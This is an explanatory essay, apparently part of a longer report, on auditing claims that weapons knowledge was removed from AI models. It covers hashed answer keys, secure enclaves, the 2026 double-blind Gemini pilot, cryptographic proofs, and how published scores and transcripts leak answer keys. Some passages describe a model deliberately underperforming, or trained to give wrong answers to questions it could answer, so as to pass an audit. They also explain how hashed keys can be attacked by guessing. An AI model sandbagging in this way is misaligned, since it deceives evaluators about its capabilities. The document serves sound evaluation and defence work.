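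All this effort may not be worthwhile, since a chatbot may add little to a nuclear weapons programme. Text can't supply plutonium or enriched uranium, and a state that can produce them presumably employs physicists. After preliminary research with nuclear security experts, the Frontier Model Forum concluded that AI could accelerate existing threats to nuclear infrastructure, for example by lowering barriers for attackers, but did not expect it to create entirely new ones. That research concerned the theft of nuclear materials and the sabotage of facilities, so it is only indirect evidence about weapon design.

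Speeding up an existing programme could still be serious. The higher of the two danger thresholds that Anthropic used until early 2026 covered substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources, including help that makes existing work much faster. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, don't need plutonium or enriched uranium. Amazon found that its Nova 2.0 Lite model improved participants' plans for such weapons.

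The doubt is a good reason to keep classified testing small. Evaluators can use university physics for most of an audit and reserve the cleared experts for the few facts that would shorten a weapons programme. If the experts can't name any such facts that a model might plausibly have learned, the developer's claim to have removed them also has little value.

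## Tests in which developer and evaluator keep their secrets from each other

Classified testing lets weapons experts question a model freely, but the developer has to hand its weights to a government, and few companies and experts can take part. In a *blind evaluation*, which requires less trust, the developer cannot see the questions, the evaluator cannot see the weights, or both. Researchers developed most blind evaluation methods to stop AI companies from training their models on test questions. An audit of removal is harder because a leaked answer is dangerous in itself and the developer wants the model to answer incorrectly.

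### Publishing an answer key as hashes

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to work backwards from the hash to the text. Websites check passwords by storing only the hash of each password, hashing whatever a visitor types in, and comparing the two.

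Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, applied this idea to answer keys. In the case of the Pellam Street bakery, whose secret is that the batter for its ginger loaf rests for nineteen hours, it would work like this:

1. The baker writes the question "How many hours does the batter rest?" and the answer "19". She joins the two and hashes the result.
2. She publishes the question and the hash but keeps the answer to herself.
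3. Fennick, the invented developer, puts the question to its model, which replies "12".
4. Fennick joins the question to "12", hashes that, and compares the result with the published hash. They differ, so the model is wrong. Fennick now knows that the batter doesn't rest for 12 hours, but not how long it does rest.

In the full version, several experts write questions and send them to an organiser with hashes of the answers. The organiser passes each question to the other experts, who answer it independently and send back hashes of their own answers. If too few of them answer, or the hashes don't match, the organiser drops the question. No document has to contain the whole answer key in readable form.

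The weakness of the method is that anyone can hash a guess. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow hashing program. If each hash takes one second on one processor, the time needed to find an answer depends on how many possibilities there are:

- An answer with four options takes at most four tries, or four seconds.
- A term from a list of 10,000 takes at most 10,000 seconds, which is under three hours.
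- A 40-bit answer has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. Trying them all would take about 35,000 years, and an attacker would need half that on average.

Few scientific questions have a 40-bit answer, meaning one about as hard to guess as three words picked at random from a list of 10,000. The baker's answer is a whole number of hours, so an attacker who tried every number up to 48 would find it in less than a minute.

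Bricman suggests settings that slow the program to about one hash a minute, so trying the list of 10,000 terms would take a week. An attacker with a thousand processors would still finish in ten minutes. The settings also make each hash use a lot of memory, which reduces the advantage of specialised chips. Salting, which means including the question in the hash, prevents an attacker from hashing a list of terms once and using the results against every question. For a test of 200 questions, at one second per hash, salting raises the time to try all 10,000 terms from under three hours to 23 days.

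A language model can shorten the search by suggesting likely answers first. Bricman acknowledges this, but replies that the aim is to make attacks unattractive rather than impossible. He adds that a model whose hundred guesses include the right answer arguably had some of the knowledge already. That is less reassuring in an audit of removal, because Fennick has an unfiltered twin of its model that would be very good at guessing, and a matching hash would confirm which guess was right. Publishing a hash has the same effect as an official marking an answer correct, except that everyone can use it, so officials could hardly publish one for a question whose answer is Restricted Data.

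The method also marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently from the expected one. "Nineteen" and "19 hours" have different hashes from "19", so Bricman limits the questions to those with one narrow, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. Underrating a model in this way would normally count against the developer, but in a removal audit it favours the developer, because a model that can still give the answer in different words appears to have lost the knowledge.

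Fennick could also lie about the result. Bricman accepts that hashmarks are useful only to people who want to know what their model can do. They would suit a developer checking its own filter before an outside audit.

A more basic objection is that everybody can read the questions, which may draw attention to a dangerous subject or contain hazardous information themselves. Hashing the answer to the bakery's question about poached pears would still leave the question readable. Bricman also worries that visible secrecy would attract people who enjoy a challenge.

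One of his remedies is to mix in decoy questions. If only a tenth of the questions are dangerous, attackers waste effort on the rest, but the total score becomes hard to interpret. A model could score 10% by answering every dangerous question correctly and no others. The evaluator could avoid this problem by asking Fennick for the result of each question and privately counting only the dangerous ones. Another remedy is to encrypt later questions so that only correct answers to earlier ones unlock them. That would work badly in an audit of removal, because the later questions would stay locked if a model had lost the first fact, even though it might still know the others.

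### How secure enclaves work

A *secure enclave* is isolated computing hardware that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can prove which program it runs. It lets an evaluator hide the questions as well as the answers.

The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who removed the memory from the machine would find only scrambled data.

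The evaluator also needs *remote attestation*, because encryption alone doesn't let her check what the program will do with her questions. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs a report of the hashes. The evaluator compares these with the hashes of software that she, or someone she trusts, has inspected, and sends her questions only if they match. Her request for the report includes a fresh number that the report must contain, so the operator can't send her an old report.

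*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two parties can use an enclave to test a model. Both first approve a program that loads the model, asks the questions and sends the replies to the agreed recipients. After each party has checked the attestation, the developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends her questions, both encrypted. The enclave shuts down when the program has finished. One party has to rent the machine, which lets it switch the machine off but gives it no other special power.

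The program itself may contain trade secrets that one party doesn't want the other to read. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list contains basic calculations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that could send data out of the enclave.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, whose guarantees also depend on the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider not conspiring against the user. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose whose attestation to believe, but they note that one broken enclave is enough to leak the secrets. For a hazardous answer key, secrecy probably matters more than a second attestation, because writing new questions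 would not make a leaked weapons fact secret again.

Enclave protections can add very little computing time. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) ran the language model Llama-2 7B on an Nvidia H100 chip, and it took about 1% longer with the protections switched on. Schnabl and colleagues used an enclave without a graphics chip, and the slowdown was much larger. A version of Llama 3.1 produced 1.84 tokens a second in their enclave, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip.

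They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed one, run on the graphics chip, scored 58.9%. In an audit, an evaluator could mistake a drop like that for the effect of removing knowledge, so they would have to compress the unfiltered twin in the same way before comparing it with the filtered model.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

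In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The partners used harmless substitutes for their secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's confidential questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Nearly all of that time went on preparing and approving the program, while moving the material and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

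Google DeepMind and its partners then ran what they describe as the first such test with real secrets on both sides, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on 27 August 2026. The participants had separate roles:

- Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models.
- MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, supplied unpublished prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark.
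- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the test with those prompts and marked the replies.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.
- OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that the parties used to submit and approve the code.

The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, along with cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The test ran on one H100 chip in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

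The pilot showed that a large company would load a commercial model into such a machine, and that outside evaluators would trust the machine with prompts they had never released. The technical report gives no scores, so readers can learn little about Gemini from the pilot.

The evaluators also had to take more on trust than the term "double-blind" suggests. Google's software for running Gemini has proprietary parts, which Trask and colleagues decided would be too much work to replace. AVERI therefore accepted that some of the code couldn't be inspected or checked against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash.

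The most serious gap was that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud provider, but here the provider was also the model's developer. AVERI therefore relied on Google for part of the evidence that Google couldn't read the prompts. That may be acceptable for a safety benchmark, but an evaluator with a hazardous answer key should insist on another company's cloud, or at least an independent verifier.

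AVERI's test also didn't measure whether knowledge had been removed. Under MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, evaluators classify each response as "violating" or "non-violating", so a model can do well just by refusing. An auditor of removal could use the same setup with different questions.

### Cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware

Cryptography can protect both sides without relying on a chip manufacturer, but it is far slower. In *secure multi-party computation*, the developer's and evaluator's machines exchange scrambled numbers and jointly calculate the result, and neither can unscramble the other's data. Rajore and colleagues also tested this on Llama-2 7B, where each sample took 12.3 seconds, compared with 0.053 seconds on an unprotected machine.

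Communication is the greater burden. For a test of 5,153 samples, the two machines would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes, or 39 gigabytes per sample. At that rate, 200 short questions would require about 7,700 gigabytes, which would take 17 hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. An evaluator could accept that delay for multiple-choice questions, but long written answers would take much longer because the model has to run again for every token it writes. The developer also has to disclose the model's architecture, and the fastest versions of the method assume that both sides follow the instructions honestly.

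A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. South, Camuto and colleagues use such proofs to confirm test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer publishes a hash of its model's weights, then proves that a model with that hash gave particular replies. Later, a customer can demand a proof that the model now in use has the same hash.

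South and colleagues' method protects the weights but not the questions, since the test inputs are public. *NanoZK* (2026), a newer system, can hide them from outside verifiers, but the company running the model can still read them. The amount of computation is also a problem, because a language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates. South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small language models. NanoZK's measurements of a complete transformer block, the unit from which language models are built, stop at a width of 128 numbers, while commercial models are thousands of numbers wide.

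Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reverse the arrangement in *P4Bench* by publishing the problems and keeping the answers private. A company whose model solves a problem submits a proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can verify the proof without learning the answer. Zhao and colleagues report that generating and checking the proofs is practical.

They tested this on two kinds of mathematical problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One is the discrete logarithm problem. A small example is finding a number *x* for which 3ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, since 3⁴ = 81 = 4 × 17 + 13, which anyone can confirm without an answer key. Arithmetic can't confirm which metal goes into a quillet, the invented weapon part, so a public test of that question would have to contain the answer in some form, perhaps as a hash, and people could attack it by guessing.

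P4Bench is also poorly suited to an audit of removal, because it lets a company prove that it has a correct answer, whereas Fennick has to show that its model doesn't. If Fennick submits no proof, the model may have failed, or Fennick may have withheld a correct answer. South and colleagues' method is better suited because it can prove that a particular model gave a wrong reply. But it can't show whether the model was trained to give wrong replies to questions it could answer.

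A relearning test would help settle that, but proving that someone ran it properly is even harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proving every step of a large language model's training as impractical with current techniques, and instead certifies properties of the finished model. An evaluator could use such a certificate to confirm how well Fennick's retrained model performed. She still wouldn't know whether Fennick had seriously tried to restore the knowledge, and Fennick would have a strong incentive not to try.

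### Benchmarks that randomise their answers

*CapBencher*, a method from 2026, lets people publish a benchmark in a form that makes cheating detectable. The benchmark's makers change each question so that it has several correct answers, then pick one at random for the key. Even a model that can solve every question can't predict which answer they picked, so its score has a ceiling. A model that scores well above the ceiling has almost certainly been exposed to the key.

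The baker could ask, "How many hours does the batter rest? Add either 0 or 1 to your answer." Both 19 and 20 are then correct, and a coin toss decides which goes into the key. On 200 such questions, a model that knew every answer would match the key about 100 times on average. The chance of it matching 130 or more times by luck is less than one in 10,000.

This works as a defence against leaked benchmarks, and it reportedly detects overfitting across a range of models and training methods. It offers little protection for hazardous information. Anyone who reads "20" in the baker's key knows that the batter rests for 19 or 20 hours, which is close enough to bake the loaf. Adding more correct answers would hide the true one better but would further lower the ceiling on scores.

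The alarm also responds to suspiciously high scores, whereas a developer who claims removal would want to cheat by lowering the score. The ceiling squeezes scores into a narrower range, so the test needs more questions. If each question has two correct answers and there are no lucky guesses, estimating how many facts a model knows takes at least twice as many questions for the same precision.

### Using these methods to audit removal

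An auditor checking whether knowledge has been removed from a model has to grade written answers, follow up on near misses, retrain the model, and convince others that the hidden questions are good. None of the methods was designed for all four of these tasks.

| Method | Marking written answers | Follow-up questions | Retraining | Checking the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed answers | No, the reply must match exactly | Each needs a new hash, and the developer sees it | The developer can do it, but nobody can confirm how well | Anyone can read them, and experts' hashes must agree |
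| Secure enclave | Yes, if the evaluator receives the replies | Yes, within agreed limits | Possible in principle | An outsider can inspect a sample |
| Multi-party computation | Possible, but slow | Possible, but slow | Rajore and colleagues did not try it | An outsider can inspect a sample |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of replies | Possible, but each token needs a proof | The developer sees them | Proving every step is impractical | The developer can read them |
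| Randomised answers | Poorly suited, since the key lists one fixed answer | Each needs a new random answer | No help | Anyone can read them |

Enclaves are the most promising option. AVERI's staff read and marked Gemini's replies themselves, so a toxicologist could do the same and notice one useful step in an otherwise wrong answer. She could also send further questions if both sides had approved a program that accepted them. Fennick would probably want to limit the number of questions, since someone with enough replies can train a copycat model.

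*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more secure AI chips, notes that hiding the test also stops a developer from training its model to underperform on the tested tasks. Without knowing the questions, Fennick couldn't remove only the facts that the evaluator planned to ask about.

An enclave could also make relearning tests easier to arrange, because neither side would have to show the other its text or weights. The enclave could retrain Fennick's model on the evaluator's text without giving either side a copy of the result, and the retrained weights would disappear when the machine shut down.

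Neither pilot tried this. The Gemini test used a single chip. The retraining attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran on two, and larger models would need many more. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters of enclaves as their next step. Retraining also involves trial and error, and both sides must approve the program again each time an engineer changes it after a failed attempt.

The evaluator also needs a version of the model without refusals, whose weights differ from those of the model Fennick sells. Its hash therefore won't match, and Fennick could have submitted an unrelated model that knows less. Schnabl and colleagues describe a system that can compress a model inside an enclave and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original, and they suggest that it could handle further training in the same way. An enclave could then take the weights Fennick sells, train away the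 refusals, and certify that the resulting model came from them.

Fennick needs some assurance that the questions it can't see are fair. Rajore and colleagues propose that an outside checker inspect a random sample. If fewer than 95% of the questions in a large set were good, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones would all pass is at most about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Before the inspection, the evaluator makes a cryptographic commitment to every question, which works like putting each one in a locked box whose contents she can't change. The enclave can then confirm that the test uses the questions she committed to.

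The checker becomes one more person who has seen hazardous questions, which is a reason to use a smaller sample. If 10 of the evaluator's 200 questions were faulty, a checker who read 60 would have about a 1 in 40 chance of missing all 10. The evaluator could also run the questions on Fennick's unfiltered twin inside the enclave and release only the score, so that nobody else would have to read them. A good score wouldn't show that the questions covered the most important facts, so Fennick would still have to rely on the question writers' judgement for that.

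Blind methods can also help check the training data. EleutherAI and OpenMined have used PySyft to let outsiders investigate a private set of training text without seeing the text. With a similar system, an evaluator might count the hazardous documents that got past Fennick's filter without revealing the search terms to Fennick.

No published account of these methods describes a test with classified information. The Gemini pilot came closest to using hazardous material because its prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but prompts that try to elicit harmful content are much less sensitive than an answer key containing details of how a weapon works. The 2024 pilot used biology questions that were already public, and Zhao and colleagues used purely mathematical problems.

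Even with encryption, tests involving nuclear secrets would probably still need an approved facility, because the law controls where Restricted Data may go and who may receive it. Cleared experts would also have to read the replies. Enclaves might be more useful inside a government laboratory, where they could hide Fennick's weights from the staff who run the machines. That would make it easier for a company to send its model there.

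## What can be published about an audit

Outsiders can act on an audit only if the evaluator reports something about the result. Each detail she adds makes the report more useful but may also help someone work out the answer key or recover the removed knowledge.

### How much a score gives away

The risk depends on what the reader already has. A member of the public who has seen neither the questions nor the model's answers learns nothing about the answer key from a score. Fennick, the invented developer, may have both if its model ran on its own machines. The figures below are for a reader like Fennick, who has the questions and the model's answers but can't tell which answers are right.

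Suppose the test has 50 questions with four options each. The whole key then contains 50 × 2 = 100 bits of information. As with the official's marks on the quillet question, "correct" beside an answer reveals 2 bits and "wrong" about 0.42. A model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so on average each mark reveals

¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42 ≈ 0.81 bits,

and 50 marks reveal about 41 bits. A total score can take only 51 values, from 0 to 50, so it reveals at most log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits in all.

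| What the evaluator publishes | Upper limit, in bits | Average if the model guesses, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | Less than 1 |
| Total score | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Scores on ten topics, five questions each | 25.8 | 19.4 |
| A mark beside every answer | 50 | 40.6 |
| The answer key | 100 | 100 |

The first four limits are averages over all the results the reader thought possible, and a surprising result can reveal much more. For example, if a reader expected the model to guess and it scored 50 out of 50, the reader can use the model's answers as an answer key.

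This is a problem if the evaluator wants to publish the unfiltered twin's score as evidence that the questions were answerable. If the twin got 48 out of 50, Fennick learns that nearly all its answers were correct. In a nuclear audit, it would be safer to report only that the twin passed an agreed minimum, such as 30.

The filtered model's marks reveal less if it lacks the knowledge, because most of its answers will be marked wrong. A very low score would reveal more. The chance of getting all 50 questions wrong by guessing is less than one in a million, so a model that scored zero would probably be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. Publishing that score would also let readers rule out one option on every question.

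Marking several models on the same questions exposes the key quickly, even if none of them knows anything. A reader can identify the right option from one tick, or from crosses against the other three. If *n* models guess independently, the chance that a question stays unresolved is

(3 × 2ⁿ − 3) / 4ⁿ.

The marks for one model leave 75% of the questions unresolved, those for five leave 9%, and those for ten leave 0.3%. With ten sets of marks, a reader would usually recover all 50 answers. Real models often make the same mistakes, so a reader would need more of them, but fewer if the models know the subject. Scale AI had results from about 30 models on its chemistry test, DualChem, and FedScoop reported overall accuracy rates.

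Publishing several total scores can also leak answers. If two versions of Fennick's model answer only one question differently, comparing their scores can show Fennick which answer is correct, just as if Fennick had changed one answer and resubmitted.

### Topics, transcripts and recovery methods

A test can reveal hazardous information even if its answer key is withheld. Readers can learn what experts fear from a list of removed topics, even if the model failed on all of them. For example, if the evaluator reports that Fennick's model cannot answer questions about storing tarrowine, the invented poison, in cold weather, a poisoner who had not considered the weather learns that it matters for storage.

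She could call the topics A to E, which would show that removal had worked unevenly without showing where. The letters would protect less if Fennick had published how many documents it removed on each topic, because readers might use those numbers to work out which topic each letter stands for. She could also use broad headings such as "production" and "storage", as long as they come from published sources and not from the experts' own analysis.

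Transcripts can reveal more than scores, because even an expert's comments on wrong answers can help readers find the right ones. If a model's answer is that the Pellam Street bakery rests its batter for 12 hours and the expert writes "too short", readers know to try longer times.

Blacking out sensitive words doesn't always hide them. If a report says "the bakery's secret ingredient is" followed by a black box, a rival who has narrowed the options to pear, pumpkin and condensed milk may be able to tell which it is from the width of the box. Replacing every deleted passage with the same short marker hides its length, but the surrounding sentences can still narrow the possibilities.

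A method that recovered removed knowledge is the most directly useful item for an attacker. If Fennick keeps its weights private, it can fix the weakness before the evaluator publishes the method. But it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so publication would make the attack on those copies permanently easier.

The evaluator can report how much work it took to recover the knowledge while withholding the method. The UK AI Security Institute does this with jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, and that the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. For removal, an evaluator might report that the knowledge returned after 200 steps of retraining. Attackers would learn from this that recovery takes little work, but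 they could discover that by trying it. Most customers could not run that test themselves.

### What AISI publishes

AISI released its first test results in May 2024, covering five models from major laboratories. It called the models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. They answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, and several did about as well as people with doctorates, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*.

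The colour pseudonyms let AISI warn the public about the general level of ability without directing anyone to the most capable model. They also made the results hard to use. Readers couldn't tell whether AISI had tested the latest versions, and journalists started guessing which models it had tested. Pseudonyms would not help in an audit of removal, because the public needs to know whether a particular developer's claim about a particular model is true.

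AISI used private material differently in the cybersecurity part of the same tests, where it ran both published challenges and private ones of its own. The models did about equally well on both, which AISI took as evidence that they had not simply memorised published solutions. Readers could therefore learn something about the public test's reliability without seeing the private one.

The later *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from more than 30 systems tested over two years. AISI wrote that it wanted to illustrate trends rather than compare specific models or developers, and many charts therefore show only the best result up to each date. AISI did not disclose details of high-risk tasks.

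It did describe the tests in general terms. The biology and chemistry sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best model was about 60% above the experts in biology, which implies a score of about 61% (38% × 1.6). A reader can work out from this that the model answered about 170 of 280 questions correctly, but not which ones.

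AISI also published a result that is much stronger evidence of danger than a question score. It asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory plans for a virology procedure, and those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan of those with only the internet. The published range, presumably a 95% interval, was 2.8 to 7.9. AISI explained its marking scale, on which a score below five out of ten means that an essential component is missing, but it did not publish the plans or the list of essential components.

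The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* states that the sensitivity of its work means "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". It lists science with dangerous uses among the institute's priorities but says it will give no details of that work. The agenda is more open about cybersecurity, reporting that the institute has more than 80 automated tests and describing how experts probe a model. It also includes a sample question about embezzlement from the institute's tests of criminal misuse.

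### How the US government stopped publishing its evaluations

AISI is most guarded about biology and chemistry. In the United States, the President ordered secrecy for tests of cyber capabilities, and officials then stopped the publication of other results.

CAISI was still evaluating models for the public record in April 2026. NIST, its parent organisation, published the findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In May, NIST said tests of forthcoming American models would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government taskforce responsible for the tests had not disclosed its benchmarks, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

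President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

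The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the pause came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally.

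On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers. He cited CAISI's work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd also supported the NSA's role, so he was asking for both kinds of work to continue.

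Some of CAISI's work was still made public. In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute listed a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. In October Scale announced DualChem, which it had developed with the centre. But in November an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, which Congress had started asking about in August.

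### The undisclosed framework and the lawsuit

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal its contents. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold, but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

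Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks and excludes open ones, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It therefore leaves out the models for which auditing removal matters most, since people can retrain open weights without supervision.

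Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and on 1 September sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its complaint, it called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

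The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. Protect Democracy shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus, who posted the first page in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) and judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including the text of the framework and the documents naming trusted partners.

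In November, news organisations reported that the government had refused to release these documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government's letter, dated 30 October, withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with it:

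- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds that included national security and the confidentiality of official deliberations.
- Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI laboratories about which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

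The national security exemption applies only to records that officials have properly classified. The White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified, which would put it outside the exemption. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

These events leave the status of biological and chemical testing unclear. The order gives no authority to classify such tests, but officials stopped CAISI's public reports on model reviews generally, and fear of biological weapons was reportedly part of the background. A government evaluator who audited the removal of chemical knowledge could therefore be unable to publish her results even though no law made them secret.

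It is also unknown whether the framework's "national security risks" include biological and chemical weapons, what the centre has found in those fields since June, and whether the halt on publication is temporary. There is no public record of the US government auditing a developer's claim to have removed weapons-relevant knowledge, though such an audit might not have been made public.

### How much secrecy an audit needs

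If an evaluator is unsure whether a detail is dangerous, withholding it is usually the smaller mistake, because she can release it later but can't make it secret again once it is published. She also can't judge a detail by itself, because a reader might combine it with last year's report or another evaluator's results.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that detailed tests of attack skills could show malicious people how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Likewise, a good test of weapons-relevant knowledge would give someone training a model to help with chemical weapons a list of what the model should know and a way to measure progress.

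Secrecy also helps keep the test results valid. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from a public website and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. They also draw on economic models of incentives, including one in which people who don't know which measure will decide their reward have to spread their effort over several. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know which topics an evaluator will test has to filter all of them.

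The best evidence for openness is that outsiders found flaws in WMDP. Because the questions were public, anyone could discover that the longest option was often correct. A secret test might contain the same flaw for years because only its owners could find it, and until they did, they would be issuing official verdicts based on faulty questions.

Secrecy also causes problems for people who are not trying to cheat. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories don't know the thresholds in the White House framework or who its trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said that researchers and US allies have to guess how the government will carry out its policy. A developer that wants to remove the right knowledge also has to guess if it can't find out what evaluators consider hazardous.

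These arguments mostly concern different documents. The case for secrecy is very strong for an answer key, a transcript containing correct steps, or a method of recovering removed knowledge. It is much weaker for the rules of an audit, such as who may request one and what counts as passing. Outsiders who haven't seen the seven-page framework can't tell whether it contains anything that would help an attacker, but a procedure for testing models normally wouldn't need to include such information.

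### Publishing the design of a test

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design consists of what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The main example of a secret test with public findings is the SAT, the American college admissions exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's tests of face recognition software are closer to an AI audit. NIST hides the test images from the companies whose software it tests, often even after the test is over, and publishes detailed results. NIST, which is CAISI's parent organisation, therefore has long experience with this approach.

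Scale discloses less about the design of SEAL, its private rankings of AI models. Truong and colleagues think this reduces trust in the rankings, especially when a company that makes benchmarks might also have commercial ties to the developers it ranks.

This approach to disclosure needs two changes for hazardous knowledge. First, the evaluator should fix the pass mark before the test and publish it, although Truong and colleagues would keep scoring thresholds hidden. Otherwise, the evaluator could call the knowledge "removed" whatever the score was. Second, the evaluator should describe what the test measures only in general terms. The College Board can announce that the SAT covers algebra, but an accurate description of a test of weapons knowledge may itself be an information hazard. DualChem's public description uses broad terms like "synthesis procedures" and "molecular design", which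 is probably about as specific as a public account should be.

Exam boards can also release old papers once they stop using them, but an evaluator can't release old questions about tarrowine because the answers will be just as dangerous in ten years.

For Fennick's audit, the evaluator might publish the following:

- Three toxicologists wrote 50 questions after Fennick had finished filtering, using papers that Fennick had not used to build its filter.
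- The pass mark was 18 or fewer correct answers. A model that guessed would exceed this about 3% of the time.
- The filtered model passed, and the unfiltered twin got more than 30 right.
- After 10,000 steps of retraining on a hazardous collection, the filtered model still scored below the twin.

This lets readers judge how demanding the audit was and tells a developer what to expect, without naming topics or showing which answers were correct. It would not satisfy a reader who suspects that the questions were trivial or that the toxicologists missed the most important facts.

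### Redacted reports and closed annexes

The evaluator could put the evidence relevant to a reader's concerns in a closed annex that only approved people may see. She should publish a hash of the annex with the public report, so that anyone who is later allowed to read the annex can confirm that nobody has changed it. Unlike a one-word answer, a long document is practically impossible to guess from its hash, particularly if she adds random text to it before hashing.

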